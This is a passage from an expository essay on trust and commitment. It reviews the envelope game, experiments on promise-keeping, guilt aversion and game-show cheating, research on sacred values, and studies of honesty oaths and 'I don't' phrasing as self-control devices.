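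| Never looks, and always cooperates | As soon as B looks | 10 | 10 |

B likes the first row best, but A has no reason to accept it. The third row is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

In general, let a be B's payoff from cooperating in a round, w the chance of another round, L and H the small and large temptations, and p now the chance of the small one. Hoffman and colleagues show that cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if a/(1 − w) is at least the average temptation, pL + (1 − p)H. Looking and cooperating anyway is an equilibrium only if a/(1 − w) is at least the large temptation, H. Here a/(1 − w) is 10, the average temptation is 5.6 and the large one is 20, so B can keep cooperating if he does not look, but if he looks and sees the large temptation, he gains more by defecting.

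In the model, A need not care whether B looks if the large temptation is below 10, because B could then open every envelope and still cooperate. A could also put up with B's defections if they did little harm. If the large temptation were above 42, the average would be above 10, and B would do better to defect in the first round without looking. Not looking is useful between these limits, when defection is sometimes very tempting, but not so often or so strongly that the relationship stops being worth keeping.

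Looking does A no harm in itself, but Hoffman and colleagues show that if there is even a small chance that B will look, A does better by paying attention to it. Neither of them has to work this out. In simulations in which more successful strategies spread through a population, many runs settled on cooperation without looking, although mutual distrust remained a possible outcome throughout. In such a population, B may simply feel that looking is wrong, and A may dislike people who look. Not every A has to punish looking. With the figures above, opening envelopes stops benefiting B once about 58% of partners would leave him for it.

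Hoffman and colleagues use the envelope game to explain love, and compare their explanation with Frank's. Critics of Frank object that a person could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. The envelope game does not have to assume this is impossible, only that a person cannot look without others noticing. People who look often give themselves away by hesitating, blushing, stammering or asking questions, and merely suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage an engagement. The assumption that looking gets noticed is easier to believe than Frank's requirement, but it is still a strong one, because a fiancé who has doubts can read about divorce law alone at night without anyone knowing.

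Under the model, a trustworthy person should ignore only the consequences for himself. Hoffman and colleagues point out that voters want a politician to think hard about casualties before invading a country, but not about his own chances of re-election.

### Would B still refuse if the envelope were open?

B in the envelope game does not find defection unthinkable. He leaves the envelope shut because he would lose a relationship worth 10 by opening it. If somebody tells him that it contains 20, and he cares only about payoffs, he will take the 20. Connie would have run to the child even if she had known exactly what she stood to gain by walking on. B avoids comparing the payoffs because he expects to lose by doing so, which makes him more like Raz's tired investor Ann than like Connie.

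An outsider can easily confuse someone whom guilt keeps honest with someone who finds cheating unthinkable. A man who cannot consider breaking his word will seldom ask for the figure in the envelope, because he has little use for it. A can learn something from this that years of good conduct would not reveal. Suppose that half of all Bs have the conscience described earlier, with guilt worth 25, and that the other half find cheating unthinkable. When the temptation is 30, both kinds keep their word every time, so after fifty honest dealings A still cannot tell which kind this B is. If a temptation of 60 is coming, the chance that B will resist it is one half, and A's expected payoff from trusting him is 10 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = −5.

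But the B with a conscience has a reason to find out whether the sum is above 35. Suppose he asks 80% of the time, and a B who finds cheating unthinkable asks 10% of the time, out of curiosity. If this B doesn't ask, A has better evidence about him than the fifty honest dealings gave. The chance that he finds cheating unthinkable rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. A's expected payoff from trusting him rises from −5 to about 4.5, so A should now accept.

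But the B with a conscience may notice this too. If he learns to keep quiet and asks only 20% of the time, silence raises the chance only from 50% to about 53%, and A again expects a loss. Whether not looking can earn trust therefore depends on how many people avoid looking only for show, which experimenters can measure.

### Do people notice, and are they right?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments in which people could help someone at a cost to themselves. In the first, they could check the exact cost before deciding. In the second, the researchers measured how long they deliberated. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted these helpers more than those who had calculated, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more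 trustworthy.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, which it records as failed. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, had more success with a similar, preregistered design.

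In an experiment on helping, 1,306 potential helpers each learned of a person who had entrusted 10p to a partner and got nothing back. Each helper had 10p and could use it to give the victim 15p. Helpers knew this would cost them between nothing and 10p, and they could check the exact cost, which was always 5p, before deciding. Each helper then played a trust game with an observer, who could send the helper up to 10p. The experimenters tripled whatever the observer sent, and the helper decided what share to return. Half of the observers could base the amount they sent on whether the helper had checked the cost.

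Among potential helpers, 78% checked when nobody could see whether they did, and 69% checked when the observer could see. People seem to know that checking looks bad, but few act on it. Those who helped without checking returned 48.7% of what they received, compared with 43.5% for those who checked first. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The observers' behaviour is less clear. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). But Engeler and Raihani's Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured a difference by a factor of six, and the gap was wider among participants who had understood the instructions very well (68.3% against 62.7%). Observers had little to lose by ignoring whether a helper had checked, because both kinds of helper were worth trusting. An observer who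 sent 10p could expect about 14.6p back from a helper who hadn't checked and about 13.1p from one who had.

Hoffman and colleagues also describe anger as "punishing without looking", and Engeler and Raihani tested something close to it in a separate experiment, where people could pay to punish the partner who had kept everything. Again, fewer of them checked the cost when observers could see (54% against 67%). But observers did not trust punishers more for not checking, and if anything sent them slightly less money. Punishers who didn't check also did not return significantly more, though there were too few of them for a strong test. This is only weak evidence against Frank's view of anger, because he argues that a reputation for anger deters cheating, and the experiment measured whether people would trust the punisher with money.

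Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, tested whether people who look at the payoffs before choosing are more selfish, and found that observers can badly misjudge this. In their first experiment, with 1,088 participants, some people chose between 20 cents each for themselves and a stranger, or 30 cents for themselves and 10 for the stranger. One group saw these amounts from the start. Another group knew only that the first option was fair and the second favoured themselves, but could ask to see the amounts. Observers earned a bonus for correctly guessing what people chose.

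Observers overestimated how many of those who looked would choose selfishly, by about 23 percentage points. People who looked were slightly less selfish than people who had seen the amounts from the start, although the difference could be due to chance. About nine in ten of those who could look did, so distrusting everyone who looks is not a useful way to pick out the cheats.

In two further experiments, Capraro and Kuilder asked people how much they usually try to find out about the consequences for themselves and others before deciding whether to help someone. In the first, with 213 people, those who said they found out more then gave less to a stranger, but their answers explained only about 3% of the variation in giving. In the second, 161 people played a prisoner's dilemma, and the link between finding out more and acting selfishly was barely statistically significant. On average, observers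 expected people who look into the consequences to be less generous, but in the first experiment 26% of observers expected them to be more generous. Some observers may think that a person who asks how large a loan a friend needs is taking the friend's trouble seriously.

Capraro and Kuilder suggest that the people who looked may have felt bad about it and made up for it by being generous, though they admit they may have missed a real effect. Either way, habitually looking seems to be a weak sign of selfishness, and looking once an even weaker one.

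None of these experiments tests the envelope game where it matters most, because the sums are pennies and cents, and nobody has a long relationship to protect or faces a temptation ten times the usual size. They may show that people who don't check costs are a little kinder in general, but not that they would turn down a fortune. Testing that would be much harder and more expensive.

Generosity is also more convincing if a person shows it before he has anything to gain. In an experiment in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), people split some money with a stranger and then played a trust game. Only some of them knew about the game when they split the money. Partners put more trust in generous people who had not known about it, as long as the partners could be sure how those people had split the money. When people could lie about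 the split, the mean ones did, and then betrayed their partners' trust.

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had people talk in groups of three for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma with each other. The participants knew about the game in advance, and after talking they predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies, reanalysed the data from all the replications they knew of, and confirmed the result. This is better support for Frank than most evidence, because the participants had a motive to deceive each other.

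But judging people better than chance may not be enough. In Gauthier's game with equal numbers of each type, cooperating is the better choice only if p is more than three times q. If people judge each type correctly 60% of the time, two cooperators recognise each other with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while a cooperator mistakes a cheat for a cooperator with probability 0.4, so p is smaller than q. People would have to be right about 79% of the time to meet that condition, and more often still if the temptation to cheat were larger.

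### Why a feeling is harder to vouch for than a contract

Fessler and Quintelier argue that signals of subjective commitment are generally less reliable than signals of objective commitment. One reason is that feelings change. A man who is sincerely in love or devoted to a cause today may not be next year. The other is that he can lie, since nobody else can inspect his feelings. Other people can inspect the external penalties that hold an objective commitment in place, and can usually see if they change. These penalties can be faked too, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws a steering wheel out of the window but has a spare.

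People can lie about their character, but Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer argue that their conduct over many years reveals it, because a cheat would have to give up many small gains to keep up the pretence and would eventually slip. Fessler and Quintelier reply that spies and sleeper agents do keep it up, because their reward is large enough to justify the sacrifice and the practice. Most defectors don't need to pretend. A man may behave honestly for twenty years, with no plan to cheat, and then meet a larger opportunity than any before. He can't recover what he gave up to build his reputation, whatever he does now. If the gain from defecting exceeds the damage to his reputation, reduced by the chance that nobody finds out, he is better off defecting. His record is therefore least useful when the stakes are high, which is when his partners most need to know whether they can trust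 him.

This is a strong argument against relying on guilt, which is a penalty that a person can weigh against the gain from defecting. It doesn't apply as easily to a man who finds defection unthinkable, because it assumes that he will compare the gain with the damage when the opportunity comes. He won't make that comparison, so sunk costs make no difference to him. But Fessler and Quintelier's other points still apply. Over the years, he may become able to consider cheating, and until a large temptation comes along, A has trouble telling him from a man who would cheat for a large enough gain.

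They advise someone with a sincere subjective commitment to add an objective one that others can see. The demoted alcoholic could prove to his employer that he has joined Alcoholics Anonymous, though this would only strengthen his resolve, not bind him. A suitor can buy an engagement ring, which he cannot take back and which by American custom costs a quarter of his annual salary. Spending that much leaves him less able to start again with someone else.

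This advice is hard to reconcile with the envelope game. A prenuptial agreement with a heavy penalty for leaving would also be an objective commitment, and it would be easier to inspect than love. But suggesting one shows that the suitor has thought about leaving and what it would cost. The ring avoids this problem because he can give up the money without either of them mentioning divorce. Objective commitments probably work best alongside a subjective one when nobody has to say what they would gain by breaking it.

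A partner may also want a commitment that allows no excuses, even good ones. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model in which some people decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and others then decide whom to trust. Those who don't contribute may have a legitimate excuse, but observers cannot be sure of it. Contributing earns trust if it shows that a person would later make the sacrifice needed to return a favour. None of the model's equilibrium conditions depend on the benefit of the contribution itself, so people may have to contribute to prove themselves even when it helps nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. When loyalty is in doubt, observers may demand these displays even from people who claim a legitimate excuse. Someone who cannot tell a partner's good excuses from bad ones may prefer a partner who never makes any, even though that partner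 will keep some promises that would have been better broken.

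## Do people treat promises and values as beyond price?

Many people say that their word is not for sale, and some say the same of their land, their faith or a child's life. Economists and psychologists have tested such claims by offering people money to break promises or give up things they call priceless. Most people keep a promise when breaking it would earn them a few dollars. It is harder to find out how they would respond to a much larger sum.

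### Promises that cost money to keep

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran an experiment much like the trust game. If player A stays out, both players get $5. If A trusts player B, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or keep $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it lands on one. Honesty therefore costs B $4. If A gets nothing, A cannot tell whether B cheated or rolled a one.

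In some sessions, B could send A a written message first. The share of Bs who chose to roll was 44% without messages and 67% with them. Charness and Dufwenberg then repeated the experiment, paying each player $7 if A stayed out. Across the sessions with messages in both experiments, 38 of the 48 Bs who had promised to roll did so (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who had made no promise (33%).

This comparison may overstate the effect of promises, because the Bs chose whether to make one. If people who mean to cheat dislike lying about it, those who promise will be more honest to begin with. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) therefore made the promise attractive to cheats. They gave workers on an online labour market a choice between 5 cents and 15 cents with a promise to pay back 5 at the end of the survey. Workers who kept the promise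 ended up with 10 cents and those who broke it with 15, so people who meant to cheat had the most reason to promise.

At the end, Woike and Kanngiesser reminded the workers of their promise and told them that keeping the money would have no bad consequences. Of those who had typed "I promise", 95% paid, as did 94% of those who had only clicked on a ready-made promise. When the request for repayment left out the word "promise", 74% paid. In a control group that could return as much or as little as they liked, 33% returned at least 5 cents.

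Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023), in *Promises on the go*, tested promises in a German university cafeteria. Students could take €1, or take €4 and promise to leave €2 in an envelope at the exit, where nobody could tell who had left what. Of those who promised, 63% left the money, compared with 22% of a control group who took the €4 without promising. In another experiment, students took €3 and a stamp and had to post a card within a week. Cards came back on time from 54% of those who promised to send one and 52% of those who ticked a box saying only that they would. The word "promise" made no difference here, perhaps because ticking the box felt like a promise anyway.

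People seem to keep such promises even when no experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeats Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove the influence of onlookers, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Reputation still matters to some people. Grubiak (2025), in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, finds that promise-keeping is high when people cannot deny responsibility for breaking a promise, but a significant number break their promises when they have a plausible excuse. Even then, they cooperate more than people who had no chance to communicate. A should therefore be more careful about relying on B's word in a business where a venture can fail for many reasons and B can blame any of them.

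### Guilt at letting someone down, or a preference for keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg attribute B's honesty to guilt aversion. In their account, people feel guilty when they believe they have left someone with less than that person expected, and they will give up money to avoid the feeling.

Suppose B believes that A puts the chance of his rolling at τ. A roll gives A $10 on average, so B believes A expects $10τ. If B takes the $14 instead, A gets nothing and B feels guilt equivalent to $10γτ, where γ measures his sensitivity to guilt. Rolling gives B $10, so he rolls if 14 − 10γτ is less than 10, which means γτ must be more than 0.4. If γ is 0.6 and B thinks A puts the chance of his rolling at 50%, his guilt is equivalent to $3. This is less than the $4 he gains by cheating, so he cheats. If he has made a promise and thinks it has raised A's estimate to 80%, his guilt rises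 to $4.80 and he rolls. In this model, a promise changes B's behaviour only by changing what he thinks A expects.

To test the model, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the Bs to guess how likely the As had thought the Bs were to roll. In the original sessions with messages, Bs who rolled guessed 73% on average, and Bs who didn't guessed 45%. This gap fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Bs who have decided to be honest assume the As expected it.

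Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, raised this objection and tested a rival account, that people simply prefer to keep their word. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because when B gives his word, A normally also expects more of him. Vanberg separated the promise from the expectation by switching partners. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged short messages in pairs before anyone knew which of the two would decide whether to roll. Most promised to roll. The computer then chose one student in each pair to decide, with €4 to gain from not rolling, and gave half of these deciders a new partner from another pair.

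The deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected as much after a switch as without one. Among deciders who had made a promise, 73% rolled when they still faced the person they had promised, but only 54% did when their new partner had received a promise from somebody else. Their estimates of what the partner expected hardly differed (0.80 and 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1), so concern about disappointing expectations does not by itself explain the gap.

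Deciders with new partners realised that a partner who had received a promise expected more than one who hadn't. Yet those who had made promises themselves rolled about equally often for both (54% and 52%). This is good evidence that a person's own promise has an effect that expectations do not explain, although the tests are based on the averages of only six sessions.

Expectations may matter as well. In Vanberg's regressions, deciders who thought their partner expected a roll were still much more likely to roll, though the causation could again run either way. Charness and Dufwenberg also found some evidence against a fixed dislike of lying. Bs who could send a message and Bs who could only receive one from A were equally likely to roll when they had the same beliefs about what A expected. But only 24 of the 42 Bs who could send a message made a promise, so the test is weak.

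Later work, including several experiments that Woike and Kanngiesser cite, mostly suggests that people act on both motives. *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?* (2020) compares promises people made to themselves with promises they made publicly, and reports strong evidence that people have internalised a norm of keeping promises. Experimenters have also blocked some promises from reaching the other person, with conflicting results on whether an undelivered promise affects the promiser's behaviour.

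A is better off with a B who prefers to keep his word than with a guilt-averse B, because the former keeps it whatever A thinks of him. Woike and Kanngiesser paid other workers to guess accurately how many people had kept the 5-cent promise. The average guess was 58%, when the true figure was 95%. If A is that pessimistic and B knows it, the guilt-averse B in the example would feel only $3.48 worth of guilt for cheating. He would then take the money because A expected so little of him.

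This preference still has a price, however. In Vanberg's experiment, about a quarter of the people who had made a promise to their own partner broke it for €4. Vanberg adds that they may have felt guilty, and that the two accounts differ only over whether guilt comes from disappointing an expectation or from failing in an obligation.

### Does keeping fall as the temptation grows?

To test whether everyone has a price for breaking their word, an experimenter would have to keep raising the offer. The share of people who keep their word will continue to fall if everyone has a price, but will level off if some people would refuse any offer. A leveling off wouldn't prove that such people exist, because someone who turned down the largest offer might have accepted a larger one.

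In their second study, Woike and Kanngiesser raised the offer tenfold for some workers. These workers could take $2 and promise to return $1, while the others could take 20 cents and promise to return 10. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task, 98% kept the promise when breaking it would have gained them 10 cents, and 89% when it would have gained them $1. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because the 99% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 18 percentage points, though Woike and Kanngiesser call the effect of the stakes negligible. It suggests that roughly one person in eleven would break the promise for $1 but not for 10 cents.

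The other 89% may have been willing to break their word for $5, or may have refused any amount. If each further tenfold increase in the temptation lowered the share who kept their word by another 9 percentage points, 62% would still keep it when offered $1,000, and 35% when offered $1 million. There is no reason to expect such a regular decline, but these results fit it as well as they fit a share that stays at 89%.

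Comparing different experiments does not help much:

| Experiment | Gain from breaking the promise | Kept the promise | Made the same choice without promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woike and Kanngiesser, first study | 5 cents | 94–95% | 33% |
| Second study, low stakes | 10 cents | 98% | 24% |
| Second study, high stakes | $1 | 89% | 11% |
| Third study | 10 cents | 73% | 34% |
| Kanngiesser and colleagues, cafeteria | €2 | 63% | 22% |
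| Charness and Dufwenberg | $4 | 79% | 33% |
| Vanberg, partner not switched | €4 | 73% | 52% |

People kept their promises more often with $4 at stake in California than with €2 at stake in Berlin. With 10 cents at stake, 98% kept their promises in one study and 73% in another. In the study with the lower rate, Woike and Kanngiesser did not remind people of their promises. They also told half the participants to guess a digit secretly and pay nothing if it matched a random one, so nobody could tell a promise-breaker from a lucky guesser. These details seem to matter no less than the amount of money, at least when the sums are this small.

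Woike and Kanngiesser also asked people to explain their decisions. Most of those who kept their promises cited norms or the agreement they had made, and on average they denied having paid only because the sum was small. One wrote that an agreement ought to be "binding regardless of the circumstances—with very rare exceptions indeed", which still leaves some room for breaking a promise. Those who broke their promises reported more negative feelings than those who kept them, and the gap was larger than in the control group. They seem to have felt that breaking a promise was wrong but did it anyway for a few cents.

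Television game shows can tempt people with more money than experimenters can afford to offer. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied 574 finalists on the British show *Golden Balls*, who played in pairs for an average jackpot of over $20,000. After a short conversation, each player secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

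Overall, 53% of players chose to split. The share fell as the jackpot rose to the median of £4,300 (about $7,500), then stayed at around 45% for larger jackpots, including some many times the median. This pattern would appear if some players would steal for a modest sum and others would not steal for any sum on offer.

Unfortunately, several other things would also explain why a player chooses not to steal. A player who expects the other to steal will get nothing either way, and may split in order to look generous on television. A player who expects to be recognised at work the next day faces an external penalty for stealing. Van den Assem and colleagues also found that players took account of how large the jackpot could have been, so a sum most people would take seriously could look like "peanuts" beside the one they had just missed. Someone with a fixed price of $1,000 would have no reason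 to care about the missed jackpot, so if people have prices, those prices apparently change with the setting.

Splitting is also not the same as keeping a promise, though a player's promise to split strongly predicted that he would. *Malleable Lies* (2019) examines what players said before the same kind of choice on a high-stakes television show. Those who spoke conditionally or only hinted that they would split were less likely to do so. Its explanation is that people who mean to defect dislike lying, so they prefer words they can later interpret as true. Some of these players would betray a stranger for thousands of pounds but still avoid a plain lie. A would do well to insist on an explicit promise, since B may find it harder to give one he does not mean.

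### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that certain values have no price. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define it as a value to which a moral community gives "infinite or transcendental significance". They call exchanging such a value for money a taboo trade-off. A person could hold his own word sacred in this sense, and a greater temptation would then make him no more likely to break it.

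In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions, he had to choose between paying for a liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, and saving the hospital a million dollars. In others, he had to choose between Johnny and another sick child. The researchers call this second choice a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred.

Readers were outraged if Robert chose the money. They also thought worse of him if he saved Johnny after long deliberation than if he saved him at once, although Johnny lived in both cases. When he had to choose between two children, readers thought better of him for deliberating longer. Readers of the taboo version were also more willing to help a campaign for organ donation afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues call this effect moral cleansing. The result suggests that merely reading about the trade-off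 made people want to reaffirm the value.

The outrage at Robert's slow decision resembles A's reaction in the envelope game when B looks inside. Such outrage gives people a reason not to be caught weighing a sacred value against money. But the readers were judging someone else and gave up nothing by condemning him, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have refused the million themselves.

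Two of the other experiments are more informative because participants had to decide what they would do. In a home insurance example, they could base prices on fire-risk statistics that also correlated with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. Racial egalitarians were the least likely to use such statistics and the angriest at people who did. They left out a fact they knew to be relevant and accepted a less accurate calculation, much as someone with one of Raz's exclusionary reasons would.

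In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues describe experiments with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some deals added a material benefit. Among people who held the issue sacred, the added benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic sacrifice of something it held sacred.

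Settlers apparently saw the extra money as an insult that made the deal worse, hence the backlash. If they had been holding out for a very high price, the money should have brought the deal closer to it or, at worst, made no difference. Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found a similar backlash in 2010 among a minority of Iranians who considered their country's nuclear programme sacred.

Symbolic concessions had a softening effect, which means that these people were open to some kinds of exchange. They seem to have ruled out money but not all compromise. The deals were also hypothetical, so people could answer angrily without giving anything up, and someone who feels insulted by an offer in a survey may still accept a real one.

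In *The Price of Your Soul* (2012), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between opposing statements about themselves, on subjects from everyday tastes to religious belief. Participants could later earn up to $100 for each answer they would disavow in writing. Two regions, the left temporoparietal junction and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, had been more active during the scan for statements that people later refused to disavow. Earlier studies had linked these regions to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people handle sacred values by consulting rules about right and wrong rather than by weighing costs and benefits.

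In 2019, Nafees Hamid and colleagues reported brain scans of men in Barcelona who supported a radical Islamist group. When the men said how willing they were to fight and die for sacred values, brain regions associated with weighing the downsides of a choice were less active than when they answered about other values.

Both results fit the idea that people do not calculate about sacred values, just as Connie did not calculate about the child. They are not strong evidence for it, because each of these regions is involved in many tasks, and researchers cannot tell from activity there which task a person is performing. Nor can they tell from a scan whether someone who turned down $100 would have turned down more.

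### How absolute is "never"?

Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner doubted that most people who claim absolute values really have them. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), where "protected" means much the same as "sacred", they took people who had rejected all trade-offs and asked them about more specific cases. Many who had said that no benefit could justify a harm accepted it when the harm was small or unlikely enough and the benefit was large. Some also withdrew their rule when asked to think of counterexamples to it. These results suggest that many people call a value absolute before they have thought of the exceptions they would accept.

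Accepting a small chance of violating a value is weaker evidence that the value has a price than accepting a small violation for money. Someone may be unable to consider killing a child for money and still drive to work, which carries a tiny risk of killing one. His value rules out choosing the death, but not every risk of it. In the same way, a man who finds it unthinkable to break his word still makes promises that an illness might prevent him from keeping. A person who says that no forest may be felled for profit, but agrees to the felling of one acre for a large enough sum, is harder to defend because he has a price per acre, even if he would be ashamed to admit it.

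Another possible reply is that the form of the question matters. *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2007) starts from research in which people appear to disregard the consequences they care about most. In an experiment published the same year, Bartels and Douglas Medin compared two ways of measuring how sensitive people with protected values are to the amount of harm a choice would do or prevent. These people were less sensitive than others when measured with one method, as earlier studies had found, but more sensitive when measured with the other. Bartels and Medin concluded that this sensitivity depends on where a person's attention is directed.

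This defends such people against the charge that they don't care about consequences, but it makes their values less useful as commitment devices. If B refuses to trade when he thinks about what he would be doing, but agrees when he thinks about what he would get, his partners can rely on him only until someone draws his attention to the gains. Anyone who wants him to trade has good reason to do that.

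Opinion surveys are therefore likely to overstate how much people find unthinkable. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a summary of Tetlock's research, about 90% of people surveyed opposed markets in human organs and in adoption. Yet a later review, *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has presented it as a routine or tragic one. These people could evidently consider the trade, even though it outraged them at first.

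## How are these mental barriers built, and how do they give way?

Nobody can make an act unthinkable just by deciding to. If B could switch such a barrier on at will, he could presumably switch it off once the 60 was on offer, and A would be no safer. But people can influence what seems to produce these barriers, such as what they have sworn, what sort of person they think they are and what they pay attention to. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on small lies, snacks and pictures of attractive strangers, so it is a better guide to making defection less likely than to making it unthinkable.

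### Swearing an oath

*Truth-telling under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an oath makes people more honest when they could gain by lying. In the experiment, a computer rolls a die and shows the result to one player, the sender, who then reports it, truthfully or not, to a second player. The second player picks a number, and both players' payoffs depend on whether it matches the die. Only the sender knows the payoffs. In one version, a successful lie raises the sender's payoff from 20 to 21 and lowers the other player's from 20 to 15. In another, it raises both payoffs from 20 to 30.

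Half of the senders received a form headed "Solemn Oath" before they entered the laboratory or knew what the experiment was about. By signing it, they swore on their honour to tell the truth throughout. They were free to refuse, and their earnings did not depend on signing, but 115 of the 120 signed. Because almost everyone signed, the oath-takers were not just the most honest people in the sample, as people who volunteer a promise may be.

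The procedure relies on a finding from social psychology that people who freely agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1972 field experiment, 11% of people gave a stranger a dime when he simply asked for it, compared with 44% when he had first asked them for the time.

The oath worked best when the instructions explicitly described false messages as lies. Under these instructions, senders lied in 25.4% of their decisions without the oath and 17.1% with it. Selfish lies fell from 35% to 16.7%, and the number of senders who never lied rose from 14 of 60 to 32 of 60. Under neutral instructions, which mentioned only choosing a message, the oath made no clear difference. In a second experiment, where each sender made only one decision, the oath reduced lying under both sets of instructions, but more under the explicit ones (from 33.3% to 12.7%).

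If the oath had made lying unthinkable, honest senders would have had less to think about. Under the explicit instructions, they did decide faster with the oath, taking a median of 26 seconds instead of 30. But nearly half of the senders under oath still lied at least once, so the oath probably worked mostly by making lying less attractive, not unthinkable. It also prevented some lies that would have benefited everyone. When a lie would have given both players another 10, the rate of lying under the explicit instructions fell from 60% to 36.7%.

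The wording of the oath may matter too. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The participants earned money in an online task and then declared their income for tax. Ten of the oaths raised the average share of income that people declared by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

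In the preprint of *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), 31.3% of people under-reported their income when they took no oath. The most effective oath named the exact act, a promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", and 18.5% of the people who took it under-reported. It raised the share of income declared by 12.6 percentage points among those who had to type it out, but by only 5 among those who ticked a box. Neither swearing "upon my honor" nor declaring oneself an honest person had a credible effect. So it seems more useful for an oath to state clearly what it forbids than to sound solemn. But this ranking is uncertain, because after correction for the number of comparisons, none of the more elaborate oaths was clearly better than a plain promise to give honest information.

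Earlier research on oaths has a mixed record. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 effects in which oaths and similar pledges raised honesty by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, or perhaps as little as 0.14 after correction for publication bias. The famous finding that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top rather than the bottom failed to replicate in 2020, and the journal retracted the original paper in 2021.

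The sums in the tax experiment were also tiny. The preprint's figures imply that the average person owed about 24p. Even under the most effective oath, nearly one in five people cheated. Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, warns in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion* that it is difficult to generalise from the game to real tax evasion.

### Being someone who doesn't

Some appeals to identity may work better than declaring oneself honest. Patrick and Hagtvedt (2012), in *"I Don't" versus "I Can't"*, argue that people resist temptation better when they refuse it by saying "I don't" rather than "I can't". "I can't eat cake" suggests that something is stopping the speaker, while "I don't eat cake" describes what she is like.

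In one experiment, 120 students rehearsed refusing unhealthy food by saying either "I don't" or "I can't." On their way out, they could take a chocolate bar or a granola bar. Of those who took one, 64% of the "don't" group chose granola, compared with 39% of the "can't" group. The phrase made a difference only to students who cared about healthy eating, so it seems to have supported a commitment they already had.

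Patrick and Hagtvedt also asked 30 women with health goals to use a strategy for ten days and report on it daily until it stopped working. Eight of the ten women asked to say "I don't" lasted the full ten days, compared with one of the ten asked to say "I can't" and three of the ten asked to just say no. The groups were very small, and the experiment measured how long the women kept reporting, not how often they resisted temptation. An effect this large from one word should be easy to reproduce, but no direct replication seems to have been published.

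"I can't" may suit some commitments better than "I don't". In two further studies, people imagined using one of the phrases to stick to a goal. They rated "I can't" as more effective when the reason for the goal lay outside themselves, such as a gym partner whose health would suffer if they skipped a session. A promise also involves somebody else, so "I can't, I promised her" may be a good way to refuse. "Can't" can also express a person's own conviction, as when Luther said that he could do no other.

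Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's paper "Identity, Morals, and Taboos" (2011) offers an explanation of why people might avoid even thinking about a trade. In their model, people are unsure of their own values and infer them from what they remember doing. They also care what they find out, so they have a reason to avoid acts that would reflect badly on them, which can include asking what they could get for something priceless.

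As a simplified example, suppose B is 80% sure that his word is not for sale, and this confidence is worth 16 to him. He hears of an offer to break a promise. There is a 10% chance that accepting would leave him 50 better off, and otherwise the offer is worthless, so finding out is worth 5 to him on average. But if he believes that only a man whose word was for sale would ask, then by asking he would lose the confidence that is worth 16 to him. He therefore doesn't ask. If men whose word is for sale don't ask either, he learns nothing new about himself by not asking and remains 80% sure.

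This is much like the envelope game, except that B is now hiding the evidence from himself instead of from A. It also has the same weakness. If somebody tells B that the offer would leave him 50 better off, he will accept it, because 50 is more than the 16 he would lose in self-respect. B would still break the taboo for a large enough gain, but he never has to face this as long as nobody names a figure. The example also suggests that a man who refuses to think about an offer may be less sure of himself than he looks. If he were certain of his values, he could ask about the offer out of curiosity without learning anything new about himself.

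Tetlock found that people wanted to reaffirm a value after merely reading about a taboo trade-off. That finding fits this model but doesn't strongly support it, because people might also reaffirm a value to impress others.

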